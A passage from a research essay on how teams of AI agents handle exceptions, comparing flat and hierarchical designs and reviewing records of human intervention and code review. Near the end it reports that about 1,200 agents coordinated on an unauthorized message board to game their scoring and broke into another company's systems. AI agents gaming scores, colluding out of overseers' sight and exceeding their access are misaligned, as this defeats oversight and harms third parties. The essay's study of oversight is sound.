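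The second position claims too much if it means that only the setter can notice a problem. The worker in Leeds was the first to learn that the company owned the building, but she didn't know the purpose, which she needed to choose a better question. The setter doesn't always know enough either. If the comparison of costs was a mistake, the second copy of Hugh can't correct it without asking the first. An exception therefore needs to go up only to the lowest level whose own question still makes sense, which will often be one level up.

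Handlers also have to respond well to unexpected answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* describes a training method in which a model learns to imitate how a person chooses sub-questions, responds to the answers and combines them. If hardly any of those answers challenge the question, the model will have few examples of how to respond when one does.

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026), a draft framework for organizations of AI agents, combines information-processing design with software recovery. It allows both local restarts and escalation. Supervisors can observe widely and flag problems but can change very little, while reviewers can approve changes when a task calls for it. Separating these roles should limit the damage from a bad supervisor, but it adds a step between finding a mistake and correcting it. Zhu reports only a prototype and small tests,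 and makes no general claim about performance. Larger tests with language models are separate evidence.

### If every exception climbs to the top

Ought's version of the thought experiment gives each person 15 minutes and 100 assistants, who each have 100 assistants of their own, and so on. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of subtasks are wrong and that each person who handles one of these exceptions spends a minute on it. The table compares how much time the person at the top spends on exceptions when whoever set the subtask settles them and when every exception is passed all the way up.

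| Levels below the top | Subtasks | Exceptions | Top person's time if setters settle them | Top person's time if all reach the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 2 | 10,100 | 101 | 1 minute | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 3 | 1,010,100 | 10,101 | 1 minute | 168 hours 21 minutes |

With three levels, if everyone on the way up also spends a minute on each exception, all the handling takes about 503 hours, or 0.2% of the 252,525 hours that the whole tree works. The main problem is that a third of this handling falls on one person, who has 15 minutes for it.

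Most organizations would be somewhere between these extremes. Let *b* be the number of subordinates each person has, *q* the share of subtasks that turn out to be wrong, *h* the time to handle one, and *r* the share of exceptions that each handler passes further up. With *d* levels below the top, the time needed at the top is

*bqh × [1 + br + (br)² + … + (br)^(d−1)].*

If each handler has *b* subordinates and passes up a share *r* of exceptions, the time the person at the top needs stays under a fixed limit when *br* is below 1, however deep the tree is. When *br* is above 1, it grows quickly with every level. Handlers with 100 subordinates each therefore have to settle more than 99% of the exceptions they receive. If they pass up 10%, the person at the top of a three-level tree needs 111 minutes. Handlers with only 5 subordinates each can pass up almost 20%, but the tree would need nine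 levels instead of three to reach a million workers, and instructions would have more chances to go wrong on the way down.

Failing to check a question can waste far more time than checking it would take. If someone just below the top of the three-level tree splits a wrong question without checking it, 10,101 people, including that person, spend 2,525 hours on it. Asking the person at the top first would take a minute. At the bottom of the tree, a wrong question wastes only 15 minutes, so asking saves much less time there, and it may be enough to answer and note the doubt.

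## Experiments with teams of AI agents

With teams of AI agents, researchers can give the same models the same job under two organizational structures and compare the results, which is nearly impossible with people. They can also compare how much computation each structure uses, usually by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

### What a manager's authority changed

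The cleanest comparison comes from *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026). Its teams wrote business reports about gaming laptops from specifications and customer reviews. A Researcher collected the facts, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer drafted the report and a Critic checked it. Everyone wrote to a shared board. A fifth agent, the Manager, passed the work along.

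In the hierarchical team, the Manager could reject any worker's output and order a revision, at most twice per report. When it did, a description of what to fix went into the worker's instructions. In the flat team, the Manager could only comment, and its prompt stated that it had no authority to reject work. Neither team had any penalty for ignoring the Manager.

The researchers randomly assigned GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 to the roles. For each of 43 laptops, a flat team and a hierarchical team with the same assignment each wrote one report, for a total of 86 runs. The same five models then graded every report from 1 to 5.

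| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness score | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat teams' reports scored higher on usefulness (p = 0.009) and clarity of writing (p = 0.03), though only by about a tenth of a point. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens.

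The difference arose during revision. The hierarchical Writer's first draft was much like the flat team's report. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised, the second draft had about two more hedging words (such as "may" and "could") per 1,000 words and typically kept 88% of the first draft. So the Writer mostly responded to criticism by softening its claims rather than rethinking them. Agachan and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency of models trained on human ratings to comply with whoever corrects them.

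The softer reports may not have been worse. Some laptops had only five reviews, so a careful analyst might well write "may". The grading models may also all penalize hedging that human readers wouldn't mind. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote each one, and they preferred the flat report in only 21 of 39 choices.

The experiment varied what the manager read as well as its authority. The hierarchical Manager read the whole board after every step and could order revisions, while the flat one reviewed only the latest output and could only comment.

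Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager send work back only when a check has found a definite fault, such as a missing section. Their data show that revising on the basis of opinion did no good, but they can't show that revising after a failed check helps, because the reports had almost no faults for a check to find. By a corrected measure, 85 of the 86 reports stated every specification correctly.

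The Manager in this experiment looked for faults that no worker had reported. This resembles the review of finished tasks in flash organizations more than a stuck worker referring a problem upward. The result is a warning about managers who intervene without being asked, but it does not show whether a worker who finds a contradiction in its instructions should be able to ask someone about it.

### A hierarchy that did better

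In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) got largely the opposite result on questions with definite answers. In their flat team, seven agents with titles such as CEO, Drafter and Reviewer worked in one shared conversation for up to three rounds. Their hierarchy divided the same roles into three layers. The executives chose how much effort and which skills a question needed, the middle layer drafted and reviewed an answer, and the last layer put it into final form.

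The experiments used three sets of questions. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and MuSR questions are about long stories such as murder mysteries. SQuAD 2.0 questions are each about a short passage, and some can't be answered from it. The scores below are out of 100.

| Questions | Model | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy | Tokens saved against flat team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
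| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 | 60% |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 52% |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 | 76% |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 46% |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 | 53% |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 | 77% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 | 79% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 | 75% |
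| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 | 77% |

The hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of nine comparisons and used fewer tokens in all nine. It still used 4 to 22 times as many tokens as a single agent.

This comparison is much less controlled than the laptop experiment, because the two teams differed in almost everything except their job titles. The executives could choose a mode in which only one agent drafted an answer, while the flat team always had seven agents reading the same conversation. Much of the saving may come from having fewer agents talk, whatever their rank. Wang and colleagues repeated each setting but don't state how many times, or how many questions they used.

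Agachan and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains the conflicting results. A reviewer can check a short factual answer against a passage, but has no such test for a business report's strategic advice. This explanation seems plausible and fits the finding that the flat teams' reports had their clearest advantage in strategic depth. But Wang and colleagues' hierarchy did worse in two of three MuSR comparisons, even though those questions also have definite answers.

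Work in OrgAgent's hierarchy flows from the top down, as in the laptop experiment. The executives configure the work at the start, and Wang and colleagues describe no step in which a Drafter that finds the question faulty sends it back to the executives. The Reviewer can ask for another draft, but that draft answers the same question.

### Hubs, trees and shared boards at equal cost

A team that uses four times as many tokens as one agent ought to do better than four agents working alone. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, built this requirement into their comparison. If a team uses *T* tokens on a question and a single agent uses *c*, the team has to compete with

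*n = T / c*

independent agents. The most demanding standard is *pass@n*, which counts a question as solved if at least one of the *n* agents gets it right. If one agent has probability *p* of solving a question, then

*pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

for that question, and the overall figure is the average over all questions. Choosing the best of *n* separate answers can't beat this, since when all of them are wrong there is no right answer to choose. A team that does beat it must have reached some right answers by exchanging information.

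When every agent could see the whole question, communication between them helped little. Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B got 91% of a set of hard science questions right with a shared board and 90% in a debate, and neither setup clearly beat a single agent.

The results were very different on HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions in which the facts shared by all four agents point to the wrong choice, and each agent also has facts that the others lack. It is as if four managers all favored the same supplier, but each had privately heard about a different problem with it.

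| What the agents exchange | Correct | Cost in single agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of any kind on a shared board | 37% | 8.6 |
| Answers and reasons, in a two-round debate | 69% | 8.8 |
| Only the facts each agent was given | 96% | 6.2 |

Forwarding facts gave the best results, with 96% accuracy, and cost the least. At the same cost, pass@n reached only 65%, and an agent with all the facts and the same budget reached 94%. The debates did worse because agents drew conclusions from their own part of the facts, and other agents adopted those conclusions. When agents attached comments to the facts they shared, accuracy was 88%, and the comments sometimes misled an agent that had all the facts.

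He and colleagues then made attention scarce by giving each agent an allowance of one message to read. Agents could give their allowance to others, so one agent could collect enough to read everything and become a hub. In a second version, a cap prevented any agent from reading everything, so the information had to pass through intermediaries, as in a tree.

| Reading rule | Structure | Correct | Cost in single agents |
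|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | No transfers | 50% | 20.3 |
| No cap | Agents organize themselves | 68% | 21.3 |
| No cap | Designed hub | 86% | 11.3 |
| Cap | Agents pass on only their own facts | 57% | 37.0 |
| Cap | Agents organize themselves | 69% | 40.7 |
| Cap | Designed tree | 80% | 10.8 |

Teams with designed structures were more accurate and used far fewer tokens than self-organizing teams, which spent about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, mostly negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. Only one of the six models He and colleagues tried formed hubs often, in about a third of its runs. These figures don't show that hubs are better than trees, because the two designs worked under different reading rules.

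The hub was the same model as the other agents, with no extra skill or authority over them. Its only advantage was that it had read everything. This fits Galbraith's explanation of upward referral better than Garicano's. Galbraith's is that higher levels have a wider view, while Garicano's is that they have greater knowledge.

But the hub was worth having only because agents could read a limited amount. When they could read everything, sending facts directly was more accurate than using a hub and cost about half as much. If an exception is simply a missing fact, a colleague who has that fact may be enough to resolve it. Under the fact-forwarding rule, agents also had to pass on their facts, so none of them had to notice that a fact was missing and ask for it.

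He and colleagues found that agents could also learn to pool facts better. They trained groups of a smaller model on their own earlier messages, using only those that passed automatic checks. Over five rounds, a group's accuracy on similar problems rose from 51% to 89%. Agents trained the same way on their solo work also improved, but stayed far behind. Poor sharing may therefore be partly due to how agents are trained, and not a fixed limit of the structure.

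### How errors spread under an orchestrator

An orchestrator can also catch mistakes before they reach the final result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) works out why this should help. Suppose *n* workers each make a mistake with probability *p*, the orchestrator catches a share *d* of the mistakes, and a single uncaught mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent, the job fails with probability

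*1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.*

If four workers each make a mistake 10% of the time, the job fails 34% of the time if nobody checks their work and about 10% of the time if the orchestrator catches three quarters of the mistakes. This assumes that the orchestrator adds no mistakes of its own, but the Manager in the laptop experiment arguably added some.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of task. Either a single agent did the work or a team did it under one of four structures. Some teams had an orchestrator, some consisted of peers who debated, some combined the two, and in others the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. The researchers gave every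 structure the same tools and tried to match the computing effort. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task, most of them on 50 to 100 examples.

The table gives the single agents' average success rate and how much higher or lower the teams' rate was, in relative terms.

| Task | One agent | With orchestrator | Peers | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
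| Web research | 32% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

On the sixth kind of task, working at a computer's command line, an orchestrator lowered success by 19%.

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read regulatory filings while another followed the news. Making an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials and make the item in three turns. In the team, the orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The team then spent its effort on messages about the job.

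The study's best-known figures are for "error amplification" relative to a single agent, which was 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already failed 53% of tasks on average, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the teams' failure rate at about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

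*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites Kim and colleagues' amplification figures, 17.2 and 4.4, next to its own results on the probability of failure, but the two works measure different things. Under the paper's theorem, a team can't multiply the probability of failure by more than its number of agents. Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four agents, so both figures are above that limit.

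Teams with an orchestrator contained errors better than teams whose agents did not communicate. But they did not consistently beat teams of peers, which did better on web research, office tasks and Minecraft. Kim and colleagues' measure of error amplification no longer predicted success once they accounted for other features of the teams. The evidence that an orchestrator helps by catching errors is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

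### Splitting after failure and voting at every step

ADaPT, a 2023 system from Archiki Prasad and colleagues, splits a task only after an agent has failed at it. MAKER, a 2025 system from Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, splits a task into the smallest possible steps before work starts.

In ADaPT, one agent first attempts the whole task and reports whether it succeeded. If it reports failure, a planner splits the task into a few subtasks. Other agents attempt these, and failed subtasks are split again, down to a set depth. Using GPT-3.5, ADaPT succeeded more often than the methods it was compared with, by up to 28 percentage points on simulated household chores, 27 on online shopping and 33 on a crafting game.

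ADaPT treats every failure as a sign that the task was too large, and splits it. This saves effort on easy tasks, which are never split, but it is the wrong response when the instructions are at fault. Splitting the search for the rent on the Leeds warehouse, for example, won't turn up a rent that doesn't exist. The method also depends on agents recognizing their own failures. An agent that answered "£0" would report success, and ADaPT would not split the task.

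MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them without a mistake. For each move, it gave a small model the current position and a fixed strategy and asked for the next move. It repeated the request until one answer had come up a set number of times more than any other, and threw out answers that were too long or had the wrong format.

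A short calculation shows why the voting matters. Let *p* be the probability that one vote is right. If votes are independent and, in the worst case, all wrong votes agree, the right move gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

*1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).*

Suppose a model gets one move in 500 wrong. With a single vote per move, it would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle. If a move needed a two-vote lead to be accepted, the model would make about four mistakes on average and would have a 1.5% chance of finishing without any. A three-vote lead would raise that chance to 99%, and would take about three votes per move, or a little over three million requests in total.

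MAKER is good evidence that a long task with near-zero uncertainty doesn't need a higher-level handler during the work. Each agent had all the information it needed, so only random errors remained, and voting dealt with them much as restarts do in Erlang.

Even a task like this needs someone above the agents to supply the right strategy. In the usual method, the smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and that direction decides where the tower ends up. If the instructions gave the wrong direction, the agents could vote correctly more than a million times, make only legal moves and still move the whole tower to the wrong peg, and adding more votes wouldn't prevent this.

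MAKER also didn't compare voting with a handler, so it can't show which would cost less. Few tasks are as fully specified as this puzzle. In Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tests, an agent had to search for each recipe before it could plan, and every team did worse than a single agent.

### Whether agents notice a bad subtask

All of these designs depend on somebody noticing when a subtask is wrong. SQuAD 2.0 gives some indirect evidence about this, because it includes unanswerable questions, for which the right response is to give no answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, single agents never withheld an answer on these questions with any of the three models. Flat teams withheld one on at most 3% of them, and hierarchies on 14% to 40%, depending on the model and how much discussion the settings allowed.

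This may explain much of the hierarchy's advantage on SQuAD 2.0. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of unanswerable questions that the team declined rose from zero to 37%. If half of the questions were unanswerable, that would account for about 18 of the 32 points gained. The layers seem to have made agents more likely to decline when a question had no answer, but even in the best setting they answered 60% of the unanswerable questions.

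A rate of exactly zero for three quite different single models is suspicious, though. Their prompt may not have made clear that "no answer" was acceptable. If so, the comparison reflects the models' instructions more than their ability to notice problems. Human workers likewise can hardly report a problem on a form that has no box for one.

An unanswerable question also differs from an underspecified one. When a passage never mentions a rent, something is clearly missing, but nothing signals the gap in the question about the Leeds warehouse because "£0" looks like a complete answer.

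Records of failed runs show that agents often guess. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and sorted the failures into 14 types. These include failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's contributions, and withholding information, which *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring teams of agents, describes as not sharing critical data with other agents.

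According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an early version of the study attributed 42% of failures to specifications, 37% to misalignment between agents and 21% to poor checking. The study later grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs, and a language model did much of the sorting. The shares depend on which systems the researchers examined. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each team shared an orchestrator and a workspace, so agents with separate employers or private information could fail in other ways. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures that developers had recorded on GitHub and found that 63% were of types with no counterpart among the study's 14. Cemri and colleagues also used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

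Agents still guessed often in more recent counts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found reasoning failures or misunderstandings of the task in 1,390 runs. In 764 of these (55%), an agent had guessed or assumed something without adequate evidence. In 300 runs, a useful result was available but agents ignored it or didn't pass it on.

These counts include only failures, so they can't show how often agents notice bad subtasks. They leave out every case where an agent asked a good question and the run then succeeded. Some guesses may also have been about facts that none of the other agents had, in which case asking them would not have helped.

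Adding more agents, whether as later stages in a chain or as peers, doesn't reliably correct mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast in which each stage passed its work to the next, and the later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticized one another's forecasts as peers, and the pressure to agree silenced a minority that was right.

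*AgentAsk* (2025) proposes training agents to ask for clarification when one agent hands work to another. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), *AgentAsk* distinguishes four causes of trouble at these handovers: gaps in data, drifting references, corrupted signals and gaps in capability. A question to the sender could fill a gap in data or clarify what a word refers to. It would help less with a gap in capability, because the work may have to go to a different agent.

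A fair test of whether agents notice missing information would give them pairs of subtasks, one complete and one lacking an essential detail, and record how often they ask about each. Both rates matter because most subtasks are presumably complete. Suppose 5% of 1,000 subtasks are incomplete, and an agent asks about 80% of the incomplete ones and 10% of the complete ones. It would ask 135 questions, 40 about incomplete subtasks and 95 about complete ones. The handler would spend about 70% of the time on unnecessary questions, even though the agent seems fairly good at telling the two kinds of subtask apart.

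### Galbraith as analogy and as test

Some of this work borrows from research on human organizations. Wang and colleagues named their agents after company officers and cited a 1971 article by Galbraith on matrix organizations as background. They argue that companies are a natural model for agents because they have refined their hierarchies over decades. Their results don't test this analogy or Galbraith's claim about uncertainty, since the scores should be the same if the three layers were called A, B and C and the prompts were otherwise equally clear.

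Rather than testing Galbraith's theory, Agachan and colleagues tested predictions from Kocak, Levinthal and Puranam's theory of how authority affects a group's beliefs. In that theory, a leader makes the group more decisive but may cause it to settle too soon on a poor answer. The laptop teams with a stronger manager, however, became less decisive. The theory assumes that people who receive criticism change their beliefs, whereas the Writer mainly changed its wording.

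Kim and colleagues come closest to testing the idea behind Galbraith's theory, that the best structure depends on the task. They measured task, structure and performance separately, as Van de Ven and Drazin's interaction approach requires, and no structure did best on every task. Using a statistical model, they also correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back.

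But the features that mattered most didn't measure uncertainty. One was whether the parts of a task could be done separately, which is closer to Thompson's interdependence. Another was how well a single agent already did, since using a team tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The measures of coordination also added little to the statistical model's accuracy. It explained 36% of the variation in success using only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, and 37% with everything else added.

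None of these comparisons tested Galbraith's argument directly. A direct test would have to keep the task and team fixed while removing more and more of the information the agents need. Researchers would then count the exceptions and see whether the orchestrator fell behind, and whether slack or direct contact between agents relieved it. He et al. came close by limiting how much each agent could read, but that made attention scarcer without making the task more uncertain.

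Overload might also look different in such a test, because a computer can start a second copy of an orchestrator immediately, while a company can't easily find a second manager with the same experience. The copy starts without what the first has read, though, and giving it all of that uses tokens. If the two copies settle exceptions without sharing their decisions, they may approve conflicting changes.

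Unlike Galbraith's specialists, agents that are copies of one model have the same abilities whatever their job titles, so splitting a task among them mainly saves time or lets each read less. When one agent can read everything the task needs, it is already a self-contained unit, and leaving the task undivided may take less work than handling exceptions between subtasks.

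## Records of AI agents at work

Some companies that use AI agents daily now publish figures on how often work comes back to a person. These records lack the controls of the experiments with agent teams, but they cover work that somebody needed done, and people with limited time handle the exceptions.

### Inside a team of agents

When a team of agents does the work, a failed subtask usually reaches another agent before it reaches a person. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to subagents that work at the same time. The lead agent waits for all of them to finish, so one slow subagent can hold up the whole search. During the wait, the lead agent can't redirect the subagents, and they can't coordinate with one another.

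The lead agent therefore deals with a bad subtask only after the results arrive, when it can change its plan or start new subagents. This resembles the one-way version of HCH, in which a copy can answer a question but can't ask what the question is for.

The lead agent in early versions often defined subtasks badly, giving short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic's engineers then instructed the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

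Restarting an agent from the beginning is expensive, so Anthropic's system saves checkpoints and resumes from the point of failure. It also retries failed steps automatically. If a tool stops working, the system notifies the agent and lets it find another way, which Anthropic said works surprisingly well. Unlike a standard Erlang supervisor, this system gives the worker the reason for the failure, so the worker can sometimes resolve the exception without a handler.

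This is an engineering account, and Anthropic did not compare the system with one whose subagents could ask questions. The account describes the system in June 2025, when Anthropic already expected that letting agents work without waiting for one another would be worth the added complexity.

### When the work comes back to a person

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents had become more successful since January but still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours.

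To get this figure, OpenAI had an AI agent classify its researchers' sessions by how long the work would have taken a person and whether it succeeded. The figure leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include many of the equivocal cases that most need a person's judgment. It also leaves out failures, so it doesn't count a researcher who intervened five times and then gave up, or an agent that failed because nobody intervened. OpenAI's post doesn't define an intervention, so a one-word approval and a complete change of plan might count the same.

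Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met its goal by its own metrics. The intervention figure is less flattering than the rest of the announcement, but outsiders cannot check either.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. At this ratio, a researcher who did nothing but watch agents could spend only about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work, so supervision has to be selective.

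Agents also seem to have taken over some exceptions that used to go to human experts. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical help channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken up the questions. Garicano's model predicts that fewer problems will reach experts when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. But the experts are then also less likely to hear about problems that an agent has answered badly.

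Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts how often Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks questions and how often people interrupt it. The unit is a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People who had used Claude Code about ten times interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

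The 9% rate and OpenAI's "over half" could describe the same behavior. If each turn has a 9% chance of an interruption, independently of the others, a task of eight turns has a 53% chance of at least one. For its own staff, Anthropic counts interventions per session, which fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while success on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Because these measures differ, readers can't use them to rank the two companies' agents.

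Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The table gives the most common ones.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
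| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Choices, access and approval make up 58% of the agent's stops. In these cases the agent mostly needs to know what the person wants or will allow, which another agent with more facts usually couldn't tell it. When a person interrupts to supply missing context or a correction, however, the agent has apparently continued without noticing that it needed help.

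Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach is close to Taylor's exception principle and saves attention in the same way. It depends on people actually watching, and a rising interruption rate is only indirect evidence that they are, because experienced users may interrupt more often if they take on harder tasks.

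Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. That is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells an agent that is more useful when it waits less for approval. Its records from other companies' software are less reassuring, because a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

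### Whether reviewers keep up

Software companies have the best records of the people who check the work. A developer submits a code change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the product.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. The researchers compared developers before and after they adopted AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated the gain at about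 1.5 times.

The company also had more active developers, so the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests the company used to receive.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
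| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers together commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 50% more reviewers, so each commented on only about 11% more on average. Almost all of the added work was approved without comment or received no human review. Each reviewer seems to have had a nearly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the company changed which work required it.

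Delays followed the same course. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. For merged pull requests that received a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by sending work around human review, and that reviewers did not get faster.

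So review was overloaded for a time, but the backlog stopped growing, unlike the one in the office example. The company used several of Galbraith's remedies at once. It found more reviewers, gave part of the checking to machines and created slack by accepting a lower standard of human review.

Some evidence also suggests that the change did little harm. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the old human reviews may have caught little, or these measures may miss the damage, since a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault. The researchers acknowledge that the measures leave out defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain.

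The researchers also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than the same author's other pull requests that month, after allowing for size. This suggests that AI-written changes are harder to review. It is poor evidence that reviewers are overloaded, because both kinds of pull request wait for the same reviewers. The researchers found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code.

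Most pull requests are finished work rather than exceptions, so the study measures how much checking people can do and provides little evidence of how often workers ask for help. It also covers only one company, which set no limit on spending for AI tools.

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already unusually low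 in early 2024, before the analysis detected any AI-written pull requests.

Giving reviewers AI tools may not solve the problem of higher review volume. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but those who used it for review did not report that the difficulty had gone away. This is only a correlation, and interviews suggested that people may adopt the tools because they already have too much to review.

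### What the records and benchmarks leave out

A count of interventions includes only what a person or an agent noticed, so a session without any may have gone well, or nobody may have looked. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attempt to game their scoring, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A count of the agents' questions to their supervisors would not have revealed this, although the agents communicated a great deal with one another.

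Benchmarks, the standard tests used to score AI models, could in principle fill this gap because their designers know in advance what is wrong with each task, but few do. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, examined 522 prominent benchmarks for six features of work in organizations, including interdependence (reliance on other people's tasks) and authority (limits on who may decide). Only 118 were described as including any of the six features; 27 included authority and 19 included interdependence.

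Their explanation is the format of benchmark tasks. A task usually arrives as a prompt that states the goal and either includes the necessary information or makes it easy to find, and the agent already has permission to act. Benchmarks tend to leave out other people who could change the situation, because they would make scores harder to compare fairly, and language models playing them may not behave as real people would. This format removes much of what makes office work difficult. After a merger, for instance, working out an employee's official start date takes simple arithmetic, but the handbook and the merger agreement may conflict, and someone else may have the right to decide between them.

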